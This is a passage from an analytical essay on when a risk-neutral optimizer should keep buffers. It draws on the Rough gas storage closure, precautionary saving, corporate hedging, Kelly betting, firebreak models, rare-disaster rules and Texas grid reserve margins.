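Pindyck's firm can wait safely because it can add capacity the moment it needs it, but a power company can't because a new unit takes time to build. Suppose the new unit would yield its 250 evenly over ten years of need, and the company learns about the need only when it begins. A unit started today would be ready by then. If the company waits, it loses 25 for every year of construction, so waiting is worth half of (150 − 25L), where L is the construction time in years. Building now is worth 25, as before. The two choices are worth the same if construction takes four years, and if it takes longer the company should build now.

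Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, study a firm, much like an electric utility, that must meet growing but uncertain demand at the lowest average cost. The firm pays for unused capacity, for shortages and for each new plant. When construction takes one year, more uncertainty leads the firm to invest later and build a larger plant. When construction takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect, and under plausible assumptions it leads the firm to invest slightly earlier and build a smaller plant. They note that a 1996 model by Bar-Ilan and Strange gave a similar result for timing.

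A long construction time therefore weakens the case for waiting, but it doesn't automatically justify extra capacity. Bar-Ilan and colleagues prove that when construction takes long enough and the firm doesn't discount future costs, it should choose the same plan as if demand were certain. The firm may well order a plant while it still has spare capacity, but only because it expects demand to grow during construction.

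Other models give mixed results. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworks the 1996 model and finds that, with a long delay, investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, describe the conventional result as the opposite, that longer delays make firms hold out for better prospects before investing. They find that this reverses if the firm can recover enough of its money or the project is growing fast enough. So a planner can't conclude from a long build time alone that it is better to build now.

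The case for a buffer is strongest when the buffer already exists, would be hard to replace, and might be needed before anyone could rebuild it. Stored energy can meet these conditions even over a few days. In *How Uncertainty Shapes Electricity Storage Decisions*, Keske, Steffen and Parsons (2026) model a grid that uses storage to cover lulls in variable renewable power. They vary the typical length of the lulls while keeping the overall distribution of renewable output the same. Longer lulls strengthen the incentive to keep the store nearly full, because an operator who empties it early may have no surplus power to refill it. They also find that models with perfect foresight overstate the value of storage, because a real operator has to decide when to fill and empty the store without knowing when the next lull will come.

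### The Rough gas store

Rough, Britain's largest gas store, was an existing buffer that its owner wound down. It is a depleted gas field under the North Sea, 18 miles off the Yorkshire coast, which British Gas converted into a store in 1985. Customers pumped gas in during the summer, when it was cheap, and took it out in winter. Rough held 3.4 billion cubic metres, according to Offshore's *Centrica to wind down gas storage at Rough in the North Sea* (2017), and could meet about a tenth of the country's demand on a peak day.

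The energy company Centrica bought the Rough gas storage site in 2002 and had to offer its capacity to other firms as a condition of owning it. When Centrica wanted to end this arrangement, it needed the competition regulator's approval. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Rough gas storage undertakings review* (2017) therefore sets out much of the reasoning behind the site's closure.

In June 2016 a safety barrier in one well failed at a pressure below 500 pounds per square inch, while the gas in the reservoir was at about 2,200. Centrica's storage subsidiary stopped injecting gas the next month. By June 2017 it had pressure-tested 21 wells and found that eight had a faulty secondary barrier. Some seals were 30 years old but designed to last 25. The subsidiary concluded that the only safe way to resume storage was to drill new wells and rebuild the offshore facility, which would cost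 about £1 billion and take around five years.

It compared this cost with the *seasonal spread*, the difference between summer and winter gas prices. It told the authority that the spread had been below 13 pence per therm since 2011 and about 6 to 7 pence for the past two years. Forward prices, which traders agree now for gas delivered later, implied a spread of less than 8 pence until at least 2021. The energy-price service ICIS reported in *Updated* (2017) that the spread for 2018 traded at 7.07 pence on the day of the closure announcement.

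Rough held about 1.3 billion therms, so filling and emptying it once a year at a spread of 7 pence would bring in an estimated £90 million. Recovering £1 billion over 25 years at 8 percent interest takes about £94 million a year. The store would lose money even before paying any wages, and it would earn nothing during the five years of construction.

This leaves out part of the option value. A customer can lock in the forward spread by buying summer gas and selling winter gas at the same time, but one with space in the store can also wait and fill it only if the spread is favourable. Suppose the spread is equally likely to be 20 pence or minus 6. The average spread is 7, but a customer who fills the store only in the good years earns an average of 10 across all years. The extra 3 pence would be worth about £40 million a year. (Rare and very expensive winters need no separate allowance, because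 forward prices already include them at whatever odds traders give.) The authority's decision cites the forward spread and the cost of rebuilding but gives no figure for this extra value, which could be substantial if spreads vary widely.

The forward prices also covered the wrong years. A rebuild started at the end of 2017 would have finished around the end of 2022, but the forecast the authority cited ran only to 2021 or a little later. Prices for the years when a rebuilt store would operate were mostly guesswork.

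### Closing the store and draining it

Refusing to rebuild was like declining to build the new unit, because Centrica would have had to spend £1 billion on a store it might not need. Other operators seem to have seen the market the same way. ScottishPower, which ran a smaller store, told the authority that returns were far below what a new site would cost. The authority concluded that any reasonable operator would probably have made the same choice.

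But Centrica also decided to drain the store, including the *cushion gas* that a gas store needs underground to keep up the pressure. Its *Cessation of Storage Operations at Rough* (2017) announced that the company would extract all the gas it could recover, an estimated 183 billion cubic feet. The authority considered the alternative of keeping open the option to restore Rough. For that, the company would have had to mothball the site and leave cushion gas in place to keep water out of the rock, while the wells went on deteriorating.

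That option was expensive. At an illustrative 40 pence a therm, the recoverable cushion gas, about 1.9 billion therms, would be worth nearly £800 million before extraction costs. At 8 percent interest, leaving it in the ground would cost up to £60 million a year. If restoring the store really took five years, that money would also have bought little protection against a sudden crisis, because work that began in the autumn of 2021 would have finished in 2026.

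The strongest case that a mistake was made concerns the years before 2017. Watt-Logic's *Gas storage after Rough* (2017) argues that narrow spreads weakened the case for maintenance and that the site deteriorated as a result. If so, savings that each looked reasonable let a buffer that was cheap to keep decay until it was expensive to rebuild. The wells were old, so it isn't clear how much maintenance could have achieved. But the Competition Commission, the authority's predecessor, had concluded in 2003 that investment at Rough would be lower under Centrica than under another owner.

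The government's energy department told the authority that Britain had enough gas without Rough, from its own production, pipelines from Norway and the Continent, and terminals for liquefied gas. Given that keeping Rough might require public money, the department was "content to see Rough close". One investment company objected that Rough was strategically important and that different regulation could attract private money to repair it. Grimwood (2017) wrote in *UK cancels Rough insurance* that the need for long-term storage as an insurance policy was "not obvious", partly because so many of the factors were hard to predict.

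### The crisis and the partial reopening

Gas prices rose steeply in the second half of 2021 and again after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. British homes still received gas, as officials had expected, but at prices that caused an energy crisis. In its assurance, the department had addressed physical supply but said little about what gas would cost.

Centrica's chief executive, Chris O'Shea, claims that a full Rough would have cut every household's energy bill by £100 in the first two years of the war. Across about 28 million households, that would be £2.8 billion, well above the cost of a rebuild. But O'Shea was seeking support for the site when he made the claim, and Gove, in *Why the UK’s energy security could be under threat*, also quotes the government's reply that gas prices "are not connected to our storage capacity". Even if O'Shea is right, the savings would have gone largely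 to households, so they wouldn't show that Centrica had misjudged its own interests. And a rebuild that began in 2017 would not have been ready for the winter of 2021.

Rough partly reopened in the autumn of 2022. It can now store up to 1.6 billion cubic metres, a little under half its old capacity, according to the news agency Report's summary of a *Telegraph* story (2026). This counts against the 2017 analysis, in which the choice was between a £1 billion rebuild and permanent closure, because a smaller store turned out to be possible within months of the invasion. It may have been possible only because a smaller store can run at lower pressure, and worthwhile only at crisis prices. Still, an analysis that included a partial reopening would have put a higher value on keeping the site and some of its gas.

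On this evidence, Centrica probably judged the store's value to itself correctly when it refused to rebuild, and what happened in 2022 doesn't prove otherwise. The modelling was weaker on the decision to drain the store, because it left out a cheaper way of bringing part of it back. Whether that error changed the decision depends on how likely Centrica should have thought a crisis was, and £60 million a year is a lot to pay for the option to use half a store.

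### Empty again

In November 2026 the store was empty, although British gas prices had reached a four-year high the month before. UA.News' *SSE may close Atwick gas storage without government support* explains that the conflict around Iran raised summer prices so much that filling a store for the winter was no longer profitable. If gas costs 110 pence a therm in summer and sells for 112 in winter, a store earns 2 pence a therm, however worried people are about supply. SSE, another energy company, has warned that it may close its own smaller store at Atwick for lack of income.

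Britain can store enough gas to cover 12 days of average winter demand, compared with three months in Germany, according to Mint's *Centrica Issues Jobs Warning as UK Rejects Gas-Storage Deal*. Rough provides about half of Britain's capacity. Centrica wants government support for a £2 billion redevelopment of Rough, and the government rejected its proposal for a short-term arrangement this winter. The energy department pointed out that only 5 percent of Britain's gas came from storage last winter. Like the standby unit's six idle years, that figure is weak evidence about what the buffer is worth.

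The department says it needs more time and will respond in 2027. Rough's current consent ends on 30 April 2027, and the regulator has already approved the end of operations, according to LBC's *Centrica warns over jobs after Government talks over Rough gas storage fail*. Centrica says it will start decommissioning if it has no decision by then. Studying a choice for longer normally keeps the options open, but here the government would have to pay to keep the store available while it decides.

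## Can a risk-neutral optimizer have a precautionary motive?

A risk-neutral optimizer can be cautious, but only if its circumstances make a shortage much worse than a surplus. In the standard theory of saving, the freelancer whose income varies from month to month has a precautionary motive only if she cares about more than her average outcome. But the risk-neutral power company kept a buffer against uncertain demand because being one unit short cost it far more than having one unit idle.

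### Saving against an uncertain income

Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, analysed a consumer who lives for two periods. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, uses a version in which she chooses her spending c in the first period to maximize

u(c) + E[v(w − c + y)]

Here w is her wealth, including the income she expects later, and y is the uncertain part of that income, which averages zero. The functions u and v give the utility of spending in each period, meaning how much she values it. At the best choice of c, one more dollar is worth as much now as it will be worth on average later:

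u′(c) = E[v′(w − c + y)]

Uncertainty changes her saving only if it changes the right-hand side, which is the average value of an extra dollar in the second period.

Suppose the freelancer earns $40,000 this year and will earn either $20,000 or $60,000 next year, with equal chances. She earns no interest and cares equally about both years. If next year's income were certain to be $40,000, she would save nothing. Suppose also that her utility is the logarithm of her spending, so that an extra dollar is worth 1/x to her when she spends x. If she saves nothing, an extra dollar next year will be worth either 1/20,000 or 1/60,000, which averages 1/30,000, while an extra dollar this year is worth only 1/40,000. She should therefore save until an extra dollar is worth as much this year as it is on average next year, which happens at about $4,500.

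She saves because a bad year raises the value of a dollar by more than a good year lowers it. In mathematical terms, the third derivative of her utility function is positive, a condition that Kimball credits to Leland and to Agnar Sandmo. Kimball calls the strength of this response *prudence* and measures it by −v‴/v″. Risk aversion depends on the second derivative instead, and a person can have it without prudence:

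| Utility of spending x | Would pay to remove the risk | Extra saving because of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: ln x | $5,360 | $4,500 |
| Quadratic: x − x²/200,000 | $3,250 | $0 |
| Linear: x | $0 | $0 |

The freelancer with quadratic utility dislikes the risk and would give up $3,250 of next year's income to avoid it. But the value of an extra dollar to her falls linearly as her spending rises, so its average over $20,000 and $60,000 equals its value at $40,000, and the risk gives her no reason to save more.

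A risk-neutral optimizer has linear utility. Every dollar has the same value in good years and bad, so spreading income out cannot change average utility. A risk-neutral freelancer who learned that her income was twice as variable as she had thought would not save more.

### When running out of cash is expensive

A large company seems to have even less reason for caution than a risk-neutral freelancer, because its shareholders usually own many other companies and can spread the risk themselves. Until the 1970s, most finance specialists concluded that a company gained nothing by *hedging*, which means taking a financial position that pays off when its business does badly. On average, hedges roughly break even.

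Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1993), in *Risk Management*, argue that hedging adds value if money from outside costs a company more than money it already has. *A Framework for Risk Management*, their version for managers, gives the reasons. Investors find it hard to tell what a company is worth and tend to read a new share issue as a sign that the managers think the shares are overpriced, so the share price falls by about 3 percent on average. Borrowing is cheaper, but a company with heavy debts may be unable to borrow more. Companies that run short of cash therefore tend to cut investment, by roughly 35 cents for each dollar of lost cash flow in one study the paper cites.

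Their example is an invented drug company, Omega, with large foreign sales. It will take in $100 million, $200 million or $300 million, with equal chances, depending on the exchange rate. It cannot borrow and doesn't want to issue shares, so it has to pay for research out of this cash. Spending $100 million on research brings in future income worth $160 million, and spending $200 million brings in $290 million. A third $100 million would add only $70 million, so Omega would rather keep that money. In millions of dollars:

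| Exchange rate | Cash taken in | Value without a hedge | Value with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar rises | 100 | 160 | 290 |
| Dollar is stable | 200 | 290 | 290 |
| Dollar falls | 300 | 390 | 290 |
| Average | 200 | 280 | 290 |

The hedge moves $100 million from the year when Omega has too much cash to the year when it has too little. It breaks even in cash but adds $10 million to Omega's average value, so a risk-neutral owner would want it.

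A cash reserve would help for the same reason. An extra $100 million in the bank would be worth $130 million if the dollar rose and $100 million otherwise, or $110 million on average. If the exchange rate were certain to be stable, it would be worth only $100 million. Uncertainty makes the reserve worth 10 percent more, so a risk-neutral Omega should hold one if doing so costs less than 10 percent. Unlike the freelancer, whose extra saving came from her tastes, Omega would save more to avoid having to cancel research.

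Bankruptcy can create a stronger motive because it ends the business and all its future profits. Bolton, Chen and Wang (2011), in *A Unified Theory of Tobin's q, Corporate Investment, Financing, and Risk Management*, model a firm whose revenue fluctuates randomly. In one version, the firm has to liquidate when its cash runs out. Each dollar of its capital would then fetch 90 cents, but would be worth $1.23 in a firm that could always raise money freely. Holding cash is costly because it earns 1 percentage point a year less than shareholders could earn elsewhere.

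The firm maximizes the average value of what it pays its shareholders, with no penalty for variation. Even so, it pays them nothing until its cash reaches 22 percent of its capital. An extra dollar adds as much as $30 to the firm's value when the reserve is almost empty, and exactly $1 once the reserve is full. The firm's value is *concave* in its cash, meaning each further dollar adds less than the one before. Bolton and colleagues write that the constraint on raising money "effectively induces 'risk aversion'". If the firm could raise money freely, shocks that affected it alone would not change its investment or its value.

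The model uses risk-adjusted probabilities, which reflect shareholders' risk aversion by giving extra weight to market-wide slumps. This adjustment isn't what makes the firm hoard, because a risk-neutral owner who believed those probabilities would make the same calculation.

The constraint also reduces investment. Even with a full reserve, the firm invests 10.6 percent of its capital a year, compared with 15.1 percent if it could raise money freely. When its cash is nearly gone, it sells capital at an annual rate of more than 60 percent to stay in business. Bolton and colleagues also cite studies in which companies with riskier earnings hold more cash. This fits their model, but managers who dislike risk would produce the same pattern.

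Costly finance doesn't always make a risk-neutral firm careful. Suppose a company has $50 million and cannot borrow, and its only project costs $100 million and returns $150 million. If it keeps its cash safe, it ends up with $50 million. If it bets everything on a fair coin, it has an even chance of reaching $100 million and completing the project, so it ends up with $75 million on average. Below the price of the project, this company does better by gambling its reserve. (Limited liability can have a similar effect near bankruptcy, because creditors bear part of the loss.)

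These models support the better-model reply. A planner who assumes that the company can always raise money cheaply will keep too little cash, and learning the true cost will correct the mistake without changing the objective. The planner also has to learn how the company would use the money, because that determines whether it should hold a reserve, as Omega should, or gamble, as the company with the single project should.

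### Betting on a favourable coin

The danger of losing everything does not by itself make a risk-neutral optimizer careful. Suppose a bettor can stake any part of her money on each of ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Her stake doubles if the coin lands heads, and she loses it otherwise. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so she maximizes her expected wealth by staking everything in every round. After ten rounds, her expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times what she started with. But she has only a 0.6 percent chance (0.6¹⁰) of winning every round and ending with 1,024 times her starting money, and otherwise she ends with nothing.

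John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed a different rule in 1956. His bettor stakes the fraction f that maximizes the average growth rate of her wealth, which means maximizing the average of its logarithm:

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. The Kelly bettor stakes 20 percent of her money each time and keeps the other 80 percent as a buffer. The table shows her wealth after ten rounds as a multiple of her starting money:

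| Stake in each round | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 63% |
| 50% | 2.59 | 0.71 | 38% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 0.6% |

As the stake rises, average wealth grows but the typical result gets worse, because the average depends increasingly on a few enormous wins. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) points out that someone who maximizes expected wealth will stake as much as the rules permit on even a slight edge, which makes ruin almost certain over many rounds. With a coin that lands heads 50.1 percent of the time, she would stake everything, while the Kelly stake would be 0.2 percent of her wealth.

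The firm in Bolton and colleagues' model is also ruined if it loses all its cash, yet it builds up a reserve. The bettor differs from the firm because she can always use more money. With n rounds to go, each dollar she holds is worth 1.2ⁿ dollars on average, whether it is her first or her millionth. The firm's first few dollars save a whole business from liquidation, but once the business is safe, each additional dollar adds only a dollar of value.

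A limit on winnings can make it better for a risk-neutral bettor, who cares only about her average payout, to hold most of her money back. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each to bet for half an hour on a simulated coin with a 60 percent chance of heads, and capped the payout at $250. Someone who staked everything on heads each time would have to win four times in a row to reach the cap, and would earn about $32 on average. In their simulations, someone who staked between 10 and 20 percent of her money each time reached the cap 95 percent of the time and earned just under $240 on average.

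The participants were mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals. Only 21 percent of them reached the maximum payout, and 28 percent went bust. Eighteen bet everything on a single flip at some point. They did not know the size of the cap until they came close to it. Large bets may also have been rational for some of them. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) shows that a bettor with logarithmic utility may rationally stake all her game money if she has enough wealth outside the game. On a single flip, such a bettor with another $100 at home should stake the whole $25, since that is 20 percent of everything she owns.

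### Does the coin refute expected value?

Some physicists take examples like this as a reason to stop using expected values for such decisions. Peters and Gell-Mann, in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), start from the difference between an average over many people and an average over time. If 1,000 people staked everything in each of ten rounds, about six would end up with 1,024 times their money and the rest would have nothing. The figure of 6.2 is the average for the whole group, and almost nobody in it experiences anything like that.

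When gains and losses multiply, as they do here, one bettor's long-run growth depends on the average logarithm. On this view, the logarithm describes how her wealth grows rather than her tastes. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) recounts that Kelly thought utility was "too general to shed any light on the specific problems" he was studying.

According to *A resource theory of gambling* (2025), the economist Paul Samuelson, the best-known critic of Kelly's rule, argued that the rule cannot be right for everyone because no single strategy maximizes every utility function. Over enough rounds, a Kelly bettor is almost certain to end up richer than someone who stakes everything each time. But her average wealth is lower however many rounds they play, so someone who cares only about the average has no reason to adopt Kelly's rule.

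*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda 2023) compares growth maximization with expected-utility maximization for an investor who divides her money between shares and a safe asset. To maximize growth, she holds a proportion in shares equal to their average return above the safe asset's, divided by the variance of the return. To maximize expected utility under a standard family of utility functions, she holds that proportion divided by γ, a measure of her risk aversion. The two proportions are equal only when γ is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility.

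If shares earn 5 percentage points more than the safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, an investor who follows the growth rule puts 125 percent of her wealth in shares, which means borrowing to invest. An investor with a γ of 3 should hold about 42 percent in shares. As γ falls towards zero, which is risk-neutrality, the best proportion grows without limit.

Toda also calls the physicists' research program pseudoscience because it has produced few testable predictions, but that criticism does not affect the coin example, where both sides agree on the arithmetic. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) treats growth maximization as expected-utility maximization with a known utility function, and says that expected-utility theory gives no reason to choose one utility function over another. The physicists offer a reason that applies when wealth multiplies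 over many rounds. That reason is weaker for someone who will bet only a few times, or whose losses do not reduce what she can stake later.

In the coin example, a bettor who cares only about her average wealth should accept a 99.4 percent chance of ending up with nothing. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a different objective, so the example does not refute expected-value maximization. A better world model would not change the risk-neutral bettor's plan, because she already knows the exact odds.

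### Firebreaks in a model forest

Carlson and Doyle (1999), in *Highly optimized tolerance*, study systems that designers or natural selection have shaped to perform well despite known hazards. Their main example is a forest on a grid. A forester decides which squares to plant, knowing how likely a spark is to land on each one. When a spark lands on a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The forester wants to maximize the *yield*, the average share of the grid that still has trees after one spark.

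A forester who maximizes yield leaves buffers. The best layouts have dense patches of trees separated by lines of empty squares that act as firebreaks. Firebreaks use up land that could grow timber, so the forester puts many where sparks are common and few where they are rare. In a companion letter, also called *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle report yields above 0.9 on a 32 by 32 grid.

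Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solve a version of this model mathematically. Take a small region where sparks land with density p, and divide it into patches of area s. For each unit of area, fires destroy ps on average, and firebreaks take up 2k/√s, where k depends on how wide the firebreaks are and on the shape of the patches. The total loss is smallest when

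s = (k/p)^(2/3)

If sparks are 1,000 times rarer in one region than in another, its patches should therefore be 100 times larger. Fires there are very unlikely, but each one burns a huge area.

Over the whole forest, this produces a *power law*. The probability of a fire larger than s is proportional to s^(−3/2), so making s ten times larger reduces that probability only about 32-fold. Very large fires are far more common than if fire sizes followed a bell curve. This happens even when the sparks follow a bell curve around one point in the forest.

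Carlson and Doyle emphasize that such a forest is fragile if a firebreak has a gap or the pattern of sparks changes. Newman and colleagues object that large fires occur even without these problems. Their forester knows the probability of a spark at every point and builds every firebreak perfectly, but accepts large fires because preventing them would sacrifice more timber than it saved on average. (A forester who knew exactly where the spark would land, and not just the odds, could leave that square empty and have no fire.) Newman and colleagues compare this with the gambler who maximizes her total return and is eventually ruined.

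### A forester who dislikes large fires

Newman and colleagues then give the forester a different objective. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, its utility is

(1 − s)^α / α

When α is 1, the forester is risk-neutral and maximizes yield as before. Lower values of α make the forester more risk-averse, and at any value below zero, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. The best patch size now satisfies

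p s^(3/2) (1 − s)^(α − 1) = λ

where λ reflects the cost of firebreaks. For small patches, 1 − s is close to 1, so the extra factor makes little difference. It matters a great deal for large ones. With α at −3 and the same price for firebreaks, a patch that would have covered 1 percent of the forest hardly changes, while one that would have covered half the forest shrinks to about a quarter.

The power law therefore holds for small fires and breaks down for large ones. With α at −5, it covers only about a fifth of the range of fire sizes, and the probability of losing nearly everything falls to almost zero. Newman and colleagues conclude that the original model needs risk-neutrality to produce a full power law. They simulated the cost of caution on a grid of 128 by 128 squares:

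| Forester's objective | Average yield |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (α = 1) | 0.904 |
| Risk-averse (α = −3) | 0.900 |
| More risk-averse (α = −5) | 0.888 |

The most cautious forester gives up less than 2 percent of the average yield. The share of the grid without trees at the end rises from 9.6 percent to 11.2 percent, an increase of about a sixth. By either measure, the loss from this protection looks small, but Newman and colleagues warn that it could certainly be larger in other models, or if firebreaks took up more land.

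They also conjecture, but did not test, that the cautious design would hold up better against mistakes. If a gap in a firebreak joined two patches, the combined patch would be smaller than in the risk-neutral forest, and so would the fire. Carlson and Doyle similarly observe that engineers often settle for less than the peak yield to guard against design flaws.

The model has little bearing on real forests, and Carlson and Doyle write that it is "at best remotely connected with forest management". In the data that Newman and colleagues cite, the probability that a real forest fire exceeds size s is roughly proportional to s^(−1/2), so a tenfold increase in s reduces that probability only about threefold. Real forests also usually have no single forester in charge. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) objects that most engineered systems are decentralized, with many owners who each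 control a small part.

Another criticism is that the result may not generalize. *Re-inventing Willis* points out that when Carlson and Doyle extended their model beyond forests, they had to assume three other power laws to get one for the size of failures. The forest calculation doesn't have this weakness, because its power law follows from the geometry of the firebreaks and a bell-curve distribution of sparks.

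The better-model reply has to account for the fact that the risk-neutral forester already knows the odds perfectly. More accurate odds would help a forester who had put firebreaks in the wrong places, but the best plan would still allow large fires. Changing the consequences of a fire could change that plan. In the model, the forester harvests once, after a single spark, and loses only the trees that burn. If losing half the forest also forced the only sawmill to close, and the forester bore that cost too, even a risk-neutral forester would have a reason to break up the largest patches.

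## Does knowing about a rare disaster justify preparing for it?

The power company in the main example faces the same choice as the risk-neutral forester once its world model includes a disaster.

So far, the company's daily demand has followed a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each day that demand doubles to 200, and that the company includes this disaster in its model and knows the odds exactly. Capacity still costs 1 per unit and each unit of shortage costs 20, so under the newsvendor rule the company still accepts a shortage on 5 percent of days. The disaster accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that 5 percent, which raises the best capacity from 116.4 to 116.5.

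When the disaster comes, the company is 83.5 units short and pays a penalty of 1,670. Spread over 1,000 days, that is 1.67 a day. Booking the missing 83.5 units would cost 83.5 a day, fifty times as much. The extra units would also prevent the ordinary shortages, but the average daily cost would still rise from about 122 to 200.

| Penalty per unit of shortage | Best capacity without the disaster | Best capacity with it |
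|---|---|---|
| 20 | 116.4 | 116.5 |
| 100 | 123.3 | 123.7 |
| 500 | 128.8 | 130.9 |
| 900 | 130.6 | 136.9 |
| 1,100 | 131.2 | 200 |

The plan changes abruptly when a unit of shortage costs 1,000 times as much as a unit of capacity. The last 50 units below 200 each cost 1 per day and are useful only once in 1,000 days, so all 50 become worth booking together when the penalty for a unit of shortage passes 1,000. A company that puts the penalty at 900 when it is really 1,100 will be 63 units short in the disaster.

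Even with perfect knowledge of the odds, therefore, the company doesn't keep a buffer against this disaster. A defender of the better-model reply can answer that the company kept every buffer worth having, which is correct at a penalty of 20. But this means that a well-informed optimizer can still be unprepared for the worst day.

### The break-even rule

The same comparison works for any buffer. If a disaster has probability q in any year, the buffer would avoid a loss of L, and holding it costs h a year, a risk-neutral owner should hold it when

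qL > h

The break-even probability is h/L. For the standby unit at the start, it was $400,000 divided by $50 million, or 0.8 percent.

In *Capacity to spare?*, Lijesen and Vollaard (2004) used this rule to work out how much idle generating capacity the Dutch government should pay for. Keeping 100 megawatts in reserve cost about €4.4 million a year, and a one-hour outage of that size at a busy time cost customers about €0.3 million, so the reserve paid for itself only if it prevented about 14 such outages a year.

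That break-even frequency is the same for outages of every size, because they assume that an outage twice as large does twice the damage and takes twice the reserve to prevent. Larger outages are rarer, so the best reserve is the one at which the expected frequency has fallen to the break-even frequency, as in the newsvendor rule. They put this reserve at 450 to 1,220 megawatts on top of the 600 already available, which would leave about 0.02 percent of demand unserved. Their method separates the two fairly solid costs from the shaky forecast of outages, so someone who distrusts the forecast can still use the figure of 14 a year.

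Discounting, which gives less weight to later costs and benefits, matters when the owner has to pay for a buffer in advance, but not when the owner pays year by year, because then each year's cost and protection are discounted equally. Suppose a town can build a flood wall for $10 million that lasts indefinitely and would prevent a $1 billion loss that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The average saving is $1 million a year. Those savings are worth $20 million today at a discount rate of 5 percent, which makes the wall worth building, but only about $8 million at 12 percent, which does not.

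The flood could come next year, and the early years account for most of the wall's value, so the loss should not be discounted as if it were about 1,000 years away. Discounting can nearly erase a loss that really is far off. A $1 billion loss that is certain to happen in 100 years counts as $370 million today at a discount rate of 1 percent, but only $7.6 million at 5 percent.

### When rare losses dominate the average

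In the main example, demand could at most double. Some losses have no such obvious limit, and the better-model reply is much stronger for those.

Let the smallest loss be 1, and let the probability that a loss exceeds x be x^(−a). This is a power law, like the one for fires in the model forest. When a is low, the probability falls slowly as losses grow, and statisticians call the distribution *heavy-tailed*.

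| Value of a | Average loss | Share of the average that comes from the worst 1 in 1,000 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 53% |
| 1 or less | infinite | – |

In the model forest, a is 1.5, so the worst 1 in 1,000 fires do about a tenth of the damage. When a is 1.1, the worst 1 in 1,000 losses do more than half of it. A planner who dismissed these losses as too unlikely to matter would estimate the average loss at about 5 instead of 11 and spend too little on protection. Correcting that mistake with a better world model would be enough to make the planner want more protection, even without a dislike of risk.

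In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman applied this reasoning to catastrophic climate change, arguing that limited data leave a heavy-tailed probability of extreme warming. His planner asks how much consumption to give up now to secure one more unit in the future. In a typical model of this kind, an extra unit is worth 1/C² to people whose consumption has fallen to a fraction C of today's. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that consumption falls to 1 percent of today's level. An extra unit would then be worth 10,000, which adds 10 to its average value. If a fall to 0.1 percent is 100 times less likely, it also adds 10, because an extra unit would then be worth 1 million. If every further tenfold fall is 100 times less likely than the one before, each adds another 10 and the average is infinite. The planner should then give up almost anything today to protect the future.

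William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result is infinite only in special cases, where the probabilities fall slowly enough and the harm can grow without limit. If consumption could not fall below 0.1 percent of today's level, the sum in the example would stop at about 21. That would justify a great deal of protection, but not an unlimited amount. Weitzman also recognized that a usable answer requires some limit, and he stressed that the answer then depends heavily on that limit.

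Weitzman's planner is risk-averse because an extra unit is worth more to people who have less. But a ceiling on losses matters to a risk-neutral planner too. If a is 0.5, the average loss is 199 when no loss can exceed 10,000, and 1,999 when the ceiling is 1 million. The planner's budget for protection could grow tenfold because of a belief about losses that hardly anyone has ever seen. So heavy tails give even a risk-neutral optimizer a good reason to prepare for disasters, but they also make its plan depend on the part of the world model that is hardest to check.

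### The best reserve margin for Texas

In January 2021, a month before a disaster in Texas, consultants published an estimate of how much reserve a risk-neutral planner should want there. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, was the only system operator in North America without a required *reserve margin*, the amount by which generating capacity exceeds expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. Instead, investors decided how much capacity to build based on the prices they expected.

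ERCOT still wanted to know which margin would be best. An earlier study by the consulting firm Brattle had put the risk-neutral optimum at 9 to 11 percent. Carden and Dombrowsky (2021), in *Estimation of the Market Equilibrium and Economically Optimal Reserve Margins*, produced a new estimate for 2024 in four steps:

1. They took the weather of each year from 1980 to 2019 and estimated the demand, wind power and solar power it would bring in every hour of 2024. All 40 years had equal weight.
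2. They combined each weather year with five possible errors in the forecast of demand growth and 50 random patterns of plant breakdowns, which made 10,000 simulated years.
3. They added up the costs in each simulated year. These included $9,000 for every megawatt-hour that customers wanted and didn't get, a price known as the *value of lost load*.
4. They repeated this at eight reserve margins, adding gas turbines at $93,500 per megawatt per year, and looked for the lowest average cost.

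The lowest average came at a margin of 11 percent.

| Reserve margin | Days with a shortage per year | Hours of shortage per year | Unserved energy per year (megawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.10 | 11.27 | 22,720 |
| 11% | 0.84 | 2.61 | 4,296 |
| 15% | 0.15 | 0.37 | 466 |
| 16% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 268 |

If blackouts were the only cost, a turbine would have to prevent about 10 hours of them a year to pay for itself ($93,500 divided by $9,000), and the best margin would be a little over 8 percent. The actual best margin is higher because a new turbine also saves fuel and reduces the need for other emergency measures, such as paying factories to shut down.

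Most North American grids plan for one shortage in ten years, which would have required a margin of 15.75 percent. Carden and Dombrowsky found that raising the margin from 10 to 15 percent added only $5 million to the average annual cost, because costs are nearly flat around the optimum. The savings in bad years were much larger. With a margin of 7 percent, a one-in-ten year cost $2.2 billion more than the average, compared with $1.2 billion more at 11 percent. As in the model forest, a planner with some aversion to bad years could get a good deal of protection for a small increase in average cost.

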